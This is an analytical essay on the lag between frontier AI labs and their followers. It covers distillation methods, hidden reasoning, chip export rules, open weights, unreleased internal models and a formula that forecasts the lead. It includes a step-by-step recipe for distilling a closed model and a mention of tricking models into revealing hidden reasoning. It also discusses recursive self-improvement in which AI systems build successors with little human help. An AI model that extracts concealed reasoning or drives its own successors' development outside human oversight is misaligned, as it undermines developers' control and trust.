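Those four months are the usual measure of how fast DeepSeek caught up. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds a much longer lag on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. R1 scored below o1 on these tasks, and so did an improved version, R1-0528, in May 2025. Models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai then roughly matched DeepSeek's but didn't pass it. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open model had caught up. Cloutier and colleagues found an intermediate lag using a composite of the benchmarks popular at the time. R1 started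 12.1 points behind on it, and R1-0528 closed that gap.

| Milestone for open models | Time after o1-preview |
|---|---|
| First capable reasoning model | 4 months |
| Same level on popular benchmarks | 8.5 months |
| Same level on WeirdML | More than 11 months |

All these figures can be right, because reproducing a method is easier than reproducing its results. DeepSeek had to know that RL on checkable problems works, and get the details right, to build a reasoning model. Matching o1 in contest mathematics also required many contest problems, which are easy to find. In WeirdML, a model has to study an unfamiliar dataset and write a program that learns from it. Practice on contest problems may not help much with that. OpenAI may have trained o1 on a wider range of tasks, or started from a better base model.

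WeirdML had only 19 tasks, with about five runs of each per model, so small differences in score mean little. But four developers stalled at about the same level, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. o3 had already raised the frontier in April 2025, a month before R1-0528 caught up with o1 on the popular tests. A lead should therefore be counted as lasting until a follower matches the leader on work the follower is unlikely to have practised.

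DeepSeek mainly worked out R1's method for itself, rather than by training on o1's answers. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused it of using American models' outputs to train R1 and its base model, V3, but o1 isn't among the models listed in their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). At least eight of the twelve listed models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1, so they can only have helped with later versions. DeepSeek could have used GPT-4o, but GPT-4o didn't reason at length, and DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero to do so by RL alone.

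R1 was also cheap to train, though less so than people often say. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, puts its training cost at under $6 million, about a thousandth of what Anthropic's chief executive had projected for frontier runs in 2025 and 2026. The $6 million comes from DeepSeek's report on V3, so it leaves out R1's own RL, and the projection was for much larger models than o1. Epoch AI's compute estimates give a fairer comparison. They put R1 at 4×10^24 FLOP and, very speculatively, o1 at 4×10^25. Part of that tenfold saving came from DeepSeek's efficient architecture, which DeepSeek didn't get from o1.

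### How distillation works

Distillation in the strict sense trains a student model to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell closed models don't normally reveal all of these, so followers train on the text instead:

1. Collect questions or tasks in the skill to be copied.
2. Send them to the teacher and save what it writes, including any code, commands and reasoning it shows.
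3. Throw out the bad answers, using tests, known solutions or another model as a judge.
4. Train the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, as in pretraining.
5. Test the student, and collect more examples where it is weak.

In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They then further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found this project among more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

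Distillation is efficient because the student trains only on successful attempts. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, RL has to generate about 100 attempts to get one success, and then gives that whole attempt a single reward. A student that trains on the teacher's solution doesn't have to generate the other 99 attempts, and it learns from every token of the solution.

Distillation doesn't take much text either. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Claude Opus 5.5 currently costs $20 per million output tokens, so that much text would cost $80,000. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would cost $2 million at the same price. So little spending is enough only because the student model has already been pretrained. Qwen2.5-72B was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, 4,500 times the 4 billion that distillation would add.

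DeepSeek published smaller models that it had distilled from R1, and their scores give an idea of what gets across:

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

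On MATH, a set of school competition problems, the smallest model keeps most of R1's score. On GPQA Diamond, the difficult science questions, it does little better than guessing, since each question has four options. A habit like working step through step and checking the result fits in a small model, but a large store of scientific facts doesn't. (R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token but stores 671 billion, so even the 32-billion model has about a twentieth of its room for facts.)

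Epoch AI estimates that reaching the same score without distillation would take several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond and more than a hundred times as much on MATH. Across a broad range of skills, the evidence suggests a severalfold saving. Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, although GPT-5 mini does much worse on some tests, especially those of factual recall.

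Distilled models are also more likely to do well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind than on other tasks. Imitation alone is unlikely to produce good reasoning across many kinds of task, so a follower probably still needs its own practice tasks and large-scale RL.

### What hiding the reasoning does

Every answer in the AIME maths contest is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a student model that sees only the answer to a problem gets at most 10 bits. A student that sees the full reasoning gets thousands of tokens of worked solution. OpenAI therefore made o1 much harder to distil by hiding its reasoning.

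A follower can still use the leader's answers to grade its own model's attempts. But if the reasoning is hidden, the follower has to train with RL, which takes far more compute than imitating the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning therefore protects the leader most against rivals that are short of chips.

A follower can also ask the teacher to explain its answer, or try to trick it into revealing the reasoning. The NSA, CISA and FBI list extracting reasoning text among the tactics of Chinese companies. A leader can hide less of an agent's work, because a customer whose code the agent is editing has to see the edits and usually the commands. A follower can train on these without the reasoning between them. The agencies say that MiniMax distilled software engineering skills from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

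The agencies also recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to customers they suspect of distillation, to make the data less useful for training. This could work against a follower that can't check the answers it collects, but it would work less well for code that the follower can run. A wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers without knowing it.

Some evidence suggests that the defences work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective. But that explanation comes from one unnamed person, and the model's size alone could have caused the delay. GLM-5.5 would have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.ai did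 release that month.

### How much of the catching up is distillation?

The American agencies say distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development. They say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took billions of tokens across millions of requests, often through resellers that hid the companies' identities. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap.

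Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to AsiaOne, when US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models.

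The agencies have evidence about who took what, but they don't measure how much it helped, which is what matters here. In at least one case, the dates limit how much it could have helped. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues, and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had about five weeks, which is too little time for Fable's outputs to have shaped the pretraining of a model with 2.78 trillion parameters. The outputs could still have improved the model a good deal late in training, when developers teach it to write code and use tools.

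Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. If distillation made a follower's compute go three times as far, a tenfold gap would act like a 3.3-fold gap. That would be a large effect, possibly the largest single one, but the Chinese companies' own engineering would still explain much of how well they keep up. A follower that relies on distillation also stays behind, because it can only copy models the leader has released. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could make developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

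### What a follower has to buy

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The comparison leaves out DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which runs its own cloud business, so it probably overstates the gap between the leaders and their best-equipped followers. The gap in training compute between American and Chinese models has grown somewhat, but Epoch AI guesses that the gap in total compute has changed little.

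Epoch AI sees no reason to expect followers to innovate faster than the leaders, and thinks the opposite more likely. A shortage of chips does push a company to look for efficient methods, and DeepSeek has found several, but the leaders also hire good researchers and pay them more. Epoch AI puts junior research salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, the leaders' salaries are about double. The leaders can also test more ideas because they have more compute to run the tests.

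Amazon's experience suggests that a follower needs good data, methods and practice tasks as well as chips. Amazon has one of the world's largest cloud businesses and no trouble with export controls, yet by Raschka's measure its open-weight model Ergo lags the frontier by almost twice as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro does. However, Amazon designed Ergo to be cheap, so it may not be the best model the company could build.

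Chinese companies got round American limits on chip exports partly by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. BIS (2026), the US export-control bureau, said it wanted to stop companies from using remote access to evade the controls on shipping chips. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips they know will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, at one site or across several linked ones.

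One such unit is a trillion operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. With the 16-bit numbers common in training, 12 million units come to 7.5×10^17 operations a second, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Chips in training typically reach around 40% of their peak speed. At that rate the permitted amount allows:

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time at the threshold |
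|---|---|---|
| R1 | 4×10^24 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3, if Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens | 1.9×10^25 | 2 years |
| The upper limit for most of 2026's Claude models | 10^26 | More than 10 years |

Using 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek does for much of its training, would roughly halve these times. Even so, a company couldn't use unlicensed overseas chips to train a current frontier model on a normal schedule. It could still train in China, with domestic chips or Nvidia chips it already has.

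Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to people who spoke to The Business Times. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Longer intervals would increase a company's average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. A company that releases every six months and is three months behind at each release is nine months behind just before the next one, and six months behind on average. With a year between releases, the average is nine months. The lag of open-weight models as a group would grow by less, because other developers release models in between.

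None of this can show up in the current figures, because data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The reported delays are forecasts, and they need to be checked against actual release dates because both companies have a reason to describe the rule as damaging or harmless, depending on whether they are talking to investors or to Washington.

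### Does it matter who has the weights?

Once a follower publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them for free. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that free weights matter less if models get their abilities from inference-time compute. If a model costs $1 billion to train and performs a billion tasks, training costs $1 per task. If running it costs another 10 cents per task, someone who gets the weights for free avoids 91% of the total cost. If each task needs 100 times as much inference, running the model costs $10 per task, and free weights save only 9%. The same chips could also run only a hundredth as many copies at once.

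Ord makes an exception for people who need only a few results. Someone trying to break into one network can afford to run a model for a long time, and extra inference lets more models reach the level required. Moonshot seems to have taken this danger seriously. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's announcement, reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from later training before publishing the weights. The model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5% to 81.0%, so it kept most of the ability.

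Grogan takes almost the opposite view of the economics. He argues that pretraining no longer protects a lead, because the training text is largely public, the methods are published, and R1 showed how cheaply a rival could follow. Models would then become a commodity, like electricity, that customers buy from the cheapest supplier, and the profits would go to companies that build products on top. Grogan wrote this in March 2026, before OpenAI's pretraining loss had finished falling and before Claude Fable 5. His claim that pretraining has stopped mattering looks weaker now, but his prediction about prices doesn't depend on it, because that prediction only requires followers' models to be good enough.

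Grogan and Ord both expect inference to become the main cost, but they disagree on whether free weights still give customers much. Ord compares an open model that needs a lot of inference with one that needs little. In 2026, however, the leading closed models also reason at length, so their customers pay for that inference plus the developer's margin. When the weights are free, competition among hosting companies can eliminate that margin.

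The releases of 2026 partly support this. Kimi K3.1 Pro is too big for most people to run themselves. At one byte per parameter, its weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. But customers can rent access to it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the American hosting company Fireworks processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. In AISI's network test, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about a seventieth as much per token as Claude Opus 4.6. Ord is right that running the weights takes hardware, but most users have rented that hardware, often for little money.

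On quality, Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest evidence that AI models are a commodity. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on its index in October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5. Moonshot built it from Kimi K3, released three months earlier, without pretraining a new model. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as a further-trained version of the same 3-trillion-parameter system. Most of the added compute went into RL.

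The average hides large differences, however. These are results from Moonshot's announcement:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Leading closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions, without tools) | 39.4% | 65.8% |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding whole programs) | 31.5% | 65.0% |

For command-line work, a customer has little reason to pay double. For the other two kinds of work, the models aren't substitutes. Cloutier and colleagues similarly kept using Claude Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their own composite. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

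A cheaper, weaker model such as Amazon's Ergo can still take business from a leader. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. A customer could try Ergo first on every task and send only the failures to Opus. For every 100 tasks, this would cost as much as 45 Opus runs (10 for the Ergo pass and 35 for the failures), which is 55% less than using Opus for everything. Anthropic would keep only the 35 tasks that Ergo failed. This works only where the customer can recognise a failure, as with code that has good tests.

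The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter model, Large 4, in October. The release adds more to the supply of open-weight models than to the evidence about followers. With Ergo, it gives customers who don't want a Chinese model at least two recent alternatives. Such models could keep pressure on prices if Chinese releases slow down, even if they don't come as close to the frontier as the Chinese models do.

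Prices and revenue so far fit a market somewhere between one with a secure leader and one where models are interchangeable. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in yearly revenue since May 2025. Over the same months, open models became good enough for much of the same work, so customers are evidently still paying extra for the best model. They may just be slow to switch, but the gaps on HLE-Diamond and ProgramBench give them a reason to stay. To catch up on those kinds of work, a follower would need more than the leader's published methods and a few billion tokens of its answers.

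## Judging what the leader gains from models it keeps to itself

In early December 2026, customers couldn't buy Anthropic's best model. Kaplan had plotted three unreleased Claude models at the end of his charts, and the company was already using the strongest of them, from November, internally. A comparison of released models leaves these out, so it can miss part of the lead. It also can't show how the company uses the extra ability before release, and the use that matters most for the lead is building the next model.

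### How far ahead the unreleased models are

机器之心 gives the values on Anthropic's charts, which allow a comparison with the best Claude model released by the same month:

| Month in 2026 | Best released model | Its AECI | Unreleased model's AECI | Difference | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Claude Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 | 0.010 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 | 0.012 |
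| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 | 0.012 |

Anthropic's best released score rose by 9.5 points from June to November, or 1.9 a month. At that pace, the 6.9-point gap is about three and a half months of progress. Anthropic's unreleased models passed Fable 5.2's score between August and September, and Fable 5.2 was still the best released model in November. Measured by those dates, the gap is shorter, at two to three months.

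The difference in score grew nearly sixfold in three months while the difference in loss barely changed, so better pretraining doesn't explain the growth. More RL might explain it, or the later models may have been closer to finished when Anthropic tested them. The August model may have been an early version of Fable 5.2, since it had almost the same loss (0.238 against 0.237).

OpenAI's chart has one unreleased model, with a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At the rate Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's 2026 models, that gap is a little over two months of progress. OpenAI gave no capability score for the unreleased model, so outsiders can't tell whose private model is better. On Anthropic's chart, GPT-6.2 Astra scores ten points below the unreleased November Claude, but that compares a released model with a private one. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal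 set-up and OpenAI's models in their public one.

Followers have unreleased models too. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro a month before it published the weights, and it must have had the model for some time before the launch. Comparing Anthropic's private model with Moonshot's published one counts the leader's waiting time but ignores the follower's. If both companies finish their models three months before releasing them, the leader's private lead is the same as its public one. If the leader waits longer than the follower, its private lead is larger by the difference.

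### Why the public gap can close while the private one grows

Suppose a leader releases a model that scores 160 and then releases nothing for a year. Its internal models keep improving by 20 points a year. A follower starts at 155 and gains 14 points a year.

| Months since the leader's release | Leader's public model | Leader's private model | Follower | Public gap | Private gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
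| 0 | 160 | 160 | 155 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 160 | 170 | 162 | −2 | 8 |
| 12 | 160 | 180 | 169 | −9 | 11 |

A narrowing gap between public models is weak evidence that the follower is catching up if the leader hasn't released anything for a while. In this example, the follower's products would match the leader's within five months, but on the day the leader released its private model, it would go from 9 points behind to 11 points ahead.

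Something like this happened on a small scale in April 2026. Anthropic was holding back Mythos when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes as about as capable as Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, though slightly worse. In the same week, DeepSeek released V4 and said it was three to six months behind the leading models. DeepSeek could hardly have known whether that was true of the leaders' private models.

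The table leaves out two other effects of holding a model back. Followers can't distil a model they can't query, so they may improve more slowly than 14 points a year. But the leader gives up the revenue that would pay for its next round of compute.

A leader may hold back its research as well as its products. 机器之心 reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. He has also suggested waiting some days between finishing a new internal model and using it for AI research. If followers don't pause, a six-week delay shortens the lead by six weeks. OpenAI makes a looser promise in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), to withhold further scaling "as needed".

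Restricting one model may slow a company less than it seems to, because the company can give the chips to another model. In August, OpenAI moved its Astra models to more secure research environments. Their share of the chips in the RL work that OpenAI analysed then fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the chips this freed. By those figures, total use fell by only about 2%.

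### How a private model could widen the lead

A leader can use a private model for research in a loop:

1. The company trains a model that is better than anything on sale.
2. It runs thousands of copies on its own research, where they write code, launch experiments, watch training runs and analyse results. All of this is inference-time compute.
3. Its researchers find better methods sooner, so the next model does more with the same training compute.
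4. The next model is also better at research, and the company puts it to work in the same way.

In the strong form of this, which AI companies call recursive self-improvement, AI systems build their successors with little human help. A follower can do the same with its own models or with the ones the leaders sell. The leader's exclusive advantage is the difference between its private model and the best one its rivals can get, plus what it saves by running the model at cost.

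That saving could be large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that the median researcher at the company used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August. A follow-up with the same title (18 November 2026) puts the figure at $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. That is well above a junior researcher's salary at OpenAI and several times what one earns at DeepSeek. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day. OpenAI pays only what the chips cost it, but a follower that wants to use OpenAI's models has to pay the list price.

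How much this speeds up research depends on how good the agents' work is. In its September report, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. In Tadepalli's rough formula from earlier, progress grows with research labour to the power 0.55. If an agent-workday were worth as much as a researcher's workday, labour would be 4.1 times as large and, by this formula, progress would be 2.2 times as fast. If it were worth a tenth as much, progress would be only 1.2 times as fast.

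### What the companies have measured

OpenAI's measure is the share of research tasks that its agents complete. An AI classifier reads the records of their work, estimates how long each task would take a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. It leaves out tasks whose outcome it can't determine. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November report's figures for work completed without human help:

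| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The estimates vary by kind of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for customers. According to the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention.

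In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Neither company's headline figure measures how well the models choose experiments. That skill could matter more for the lead than writing code faster, because running more agents doesn't give a company more chips to experiment with. In Tadepalli's formula, if a model helped a company get twice as much out of the same experimental compute, the company would progress about 1.4 times as fast. If the leader kept that model to itself, followers wouldn't get the speedup.

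### Does more AI work mean faster progress?

The companies' measures rely partly on AI models to rate the work of AI models. OpenAI's success rate also covers only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. If researchers delegate the tasks they expect an agent to manage, and if the classifier can most easily judge routine work, 46% overstates the success rate for research as a whole. Both biases could change over time. Researchers who come to trust their agents will give them harder tasks, which would make real improvement look smaller.

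Companies can also have reasons to understate the effect. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an Anthropic risk report from August. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speed-up from AI. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

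Even accurate measures of AI work would be a poor guide to the pace of progress. Suppose agents do half of a project ten times as fast as people and can't help with the rest. A project that took 100 days now takes 55, and if the agents became infinitely fast it would still take 50. Anthropic's 26% has a similar limit. If the work that Claude led took no human time at all, the same staff would get through only about 1.35 times as much. (Claude presumably helps with the other 74% as well, so this isn't a limit on its total effect.)

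More code is weaker evidence still. OpenAI admits that its researchers' code output is easy to count but has an uncertain relationship to research progress. Experiments per researcher, which seems closer to a measure of real progress, reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown a lot. Extra code helps only if there are chips to test it on, and OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear. Pachocki writes that meaningful progress in algorithms "tends to correlate with access to compute".

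METR's assessment of Anthropic avoids much of this by measuring the models that come out of the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR estimates that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

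METR gets a lower figure, 1.4, when it includes models from all developers, and it offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 is too low.

Working out how much of the speed-up AI caused is harder than measuring the speed-up. METR credits AI with most of the current acceleration but thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. dprkay lists several possible factors. Two of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor. Another favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted except for the words "non-AI factor". According to METR, Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could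 accelerate other AI developers". That suggests the company believes it knows things its rivals don't, but readers can't judge how much of the acceleration those things explain.

### Naam's case that the loop is weak

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the feedback loop is real but far too weak to sustain itself. He estimates that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that large increases in AI use lead to much smaller gains in progress. He also thinks new ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so companies need exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI, just to keep up their present pace. In September he saw no sign of runaway acceleration, and he thinks OpenAI's own data show that the loop is weak.

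A loop sustains itself if each gain leads to another at least as large. By his estimate, today's loop has a fifth to a tenth of that strength. In a simple calculation, an initial gain of 10 points would then lead to another 1 or 2, then to a few tenths of a point, and so on, for a total of 11.1 to 12.5 points. The loop would boost progress by 11% to 25% without causing runaway growth.

But a lead can grow without an explosion. Suppose a leader and a follower would both gain 14 points a year, and only the leader gets a boost of that size. The gap would then grow by 1.6 to 3.5 points a year, or one to three months of progress at the follower's pace. That would add considerably to a public lead of three to seven months. But the follower has a loop of its own, so only the difference in strength between the two loops would widen the gap.

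Naam also wrote before METR published its assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July. METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues from the assessment that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold in its own policy. That threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Anthropic itself told investors that it "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold.

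This is good evidence against the claim that nothing has sped up, but weaker evidence against Naam's main claim, because one doubling of the pace doesn't prove that another will follow. Anthropic also doubled its pace while its researchers' use of AI was rising steeply, and that rise can't continue for long. dprkay estimates that even if AI costs OpenAI only a tenth of the list price, its spending on AI per researcher can double only a few more times before OpenAI can't afford it. Naam grants that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that settling the question will take better data.

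### What would show that the feedback is widening the lead

The clearest sign that a leader gains from models it keeps to itself would be its rate of algorithmic progress rising above its followers' for several releases in a row. Greater capability alone isn't enough evidence, because a company can also get it by buying more chips. The comparison with followers is needed because everyone can speed up at once, for example by renting Opus 5.5, without changing the lead.

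One release isn't enough to judge by either, because a single jump could come from a larger model or from a backlog of improvements, as probably happened with OpenAI's pretraining in 2026. The expected difference between the leader and its followers is also small compared with the uncertainty. If the leader's methods cut the compute needed tenfold a year and its followers' cut it sixfold, a year of that difference amounts to less than two months of frontier progress on the *Rosetta Stone* scale. Estimates of the factor by which methods cut compute each year range from one to 50.

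An early version of the test found no gain. Anthropic already had Mythos Preview when it released Claude Opus 4.7, yet Opus 4.7 scored about where the old trend predicted. A commenter on *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* concluded that Mythos probably hadn't sped up research enough to improve Opus. But it may have been too soon to tell. dprkay guesses that better pretraining methods take three to six months longer to show up in a finished model than improvements to later training, and researchers need time to learn to use a new model well.

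Opus models have since improved at about 35 points a year by dprkay's fit, faster than the Mythos line, but dprkay suspects that Anthropic distilled Mythos into them. Distillation would be a benefit of owning a private model, since it improves the company's cheaper products, but the resulting gains wouldn't show that research had sped up. An Opus model can learn from Mythos only until it catches up. A better test is therefore how fast the company's strongest model improves, with each model dated from when it finished training.

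The public record shows no such divergence for followers yet. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the released frontier in December, and AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had held roughly steady since July. Anthropic's unreleased models did move further ahead of its own products from August to November, but three models over three months are too few to establish a trend. To run the test properly, outsiders would need the training compute and completion date of each leading model, including the unreleased ones. The evaluators now embedded at OpenAI and Anthropic are best placed to collect and publish these figures, if the companies let them.

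## Turning a difference in compute into a forecast of the lead

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about eight months behind if both companies use the same methods and keep growing at recent rates. The forecast needs only three numbers: how much more compute the leader has, how fast training compute is growing, and how fast methods are improving.

Suppose the leader's effective compute is E today and grows by a factor of g each year. The follower has E/R and grows at the same rate, so after T years it has g^T·E/R. It reaches the leader's present level when that equals E, which means g^T = R, or:

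lead in years = ln R / ln g

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, and the *Rosetta Stone* paper estimates that efficiency improves sixfold a year, so g is about 30. A reasonable starting value for R is 10, because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The lead is then ln(10)/ln(30) = 2.30/3.40 = 0.68 years, or 8.1 months. If g fell to 6, for example because training compute stopped growing while methods kept improving, the lead would be about 15 months.

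| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lead if R = 3 | Lead if R = 10 | Lead if R = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 7 months | 15 months | 23 months |
| 15 times | 5 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| 30 times | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 100 times | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |

Growth in efficiency is the weakest input. *Rosetta Stone* gives a range of 1 to 50 times a year, so with R = 10 the lead could be anywhere from 17 months at the slowest growth to 5 months at the fastest.

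The compute ratio matters less than one might expect, because doubling it adds only 2.4 months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts America's advantage over China at nine to one, which gives 7.8 months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the US since 2022 and about 10% to China, which gives 7.0. (Both ratios compare countries, so they only roughly indicate the gap between two companies.)

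Careful estimates of the actual lag in 2026 ranged from three to ten months, so the forecast is roughly right but towards the high end. At g = 30, a lag of four months implies an effective ratio of 3.1, and a lag of seven months implies 7.3. Either the followers have more compute than the spending figures suggest, or they get more out of it than the formula assumes.

### Why diminishing returns don't shorten the lead

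The scaling exponent doesn't appear in the formula, so diminishing returns change the size of the gap but not the lead in months, as in the worked example for pretraining loss. How large the gap looks depends on what you measure. Here is the same lead of 8.1 months on three scales, with the compute ratio fixed at ten:

| | Gap today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss, from 10^26 effective FLOP | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
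| An index that rises 14 points a year | 9.5 points | 9.5 points | 9.5 points |
| Length of task, doubling every 7 months from 10 hours | 5.5 hours | 18 hours | 60 hours |

The follower is still the same length of time behind the leader, even though someone who looked only at loss would conclude that it was catching up, and someone who looked only at task length that it was falling further behind.

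A general slowdown, by contrast, gradually lengthens the lead, because the follower takes longer to make the same progress. If total growth fell from 30-fold to 6-fold a year tomorrow, the measured lag would start at 8 months and grow by nearly half a month every month, so that 15 months from now it would be 15 months. A forecaster could easily mistake this for the leader progressing faster than the follower.

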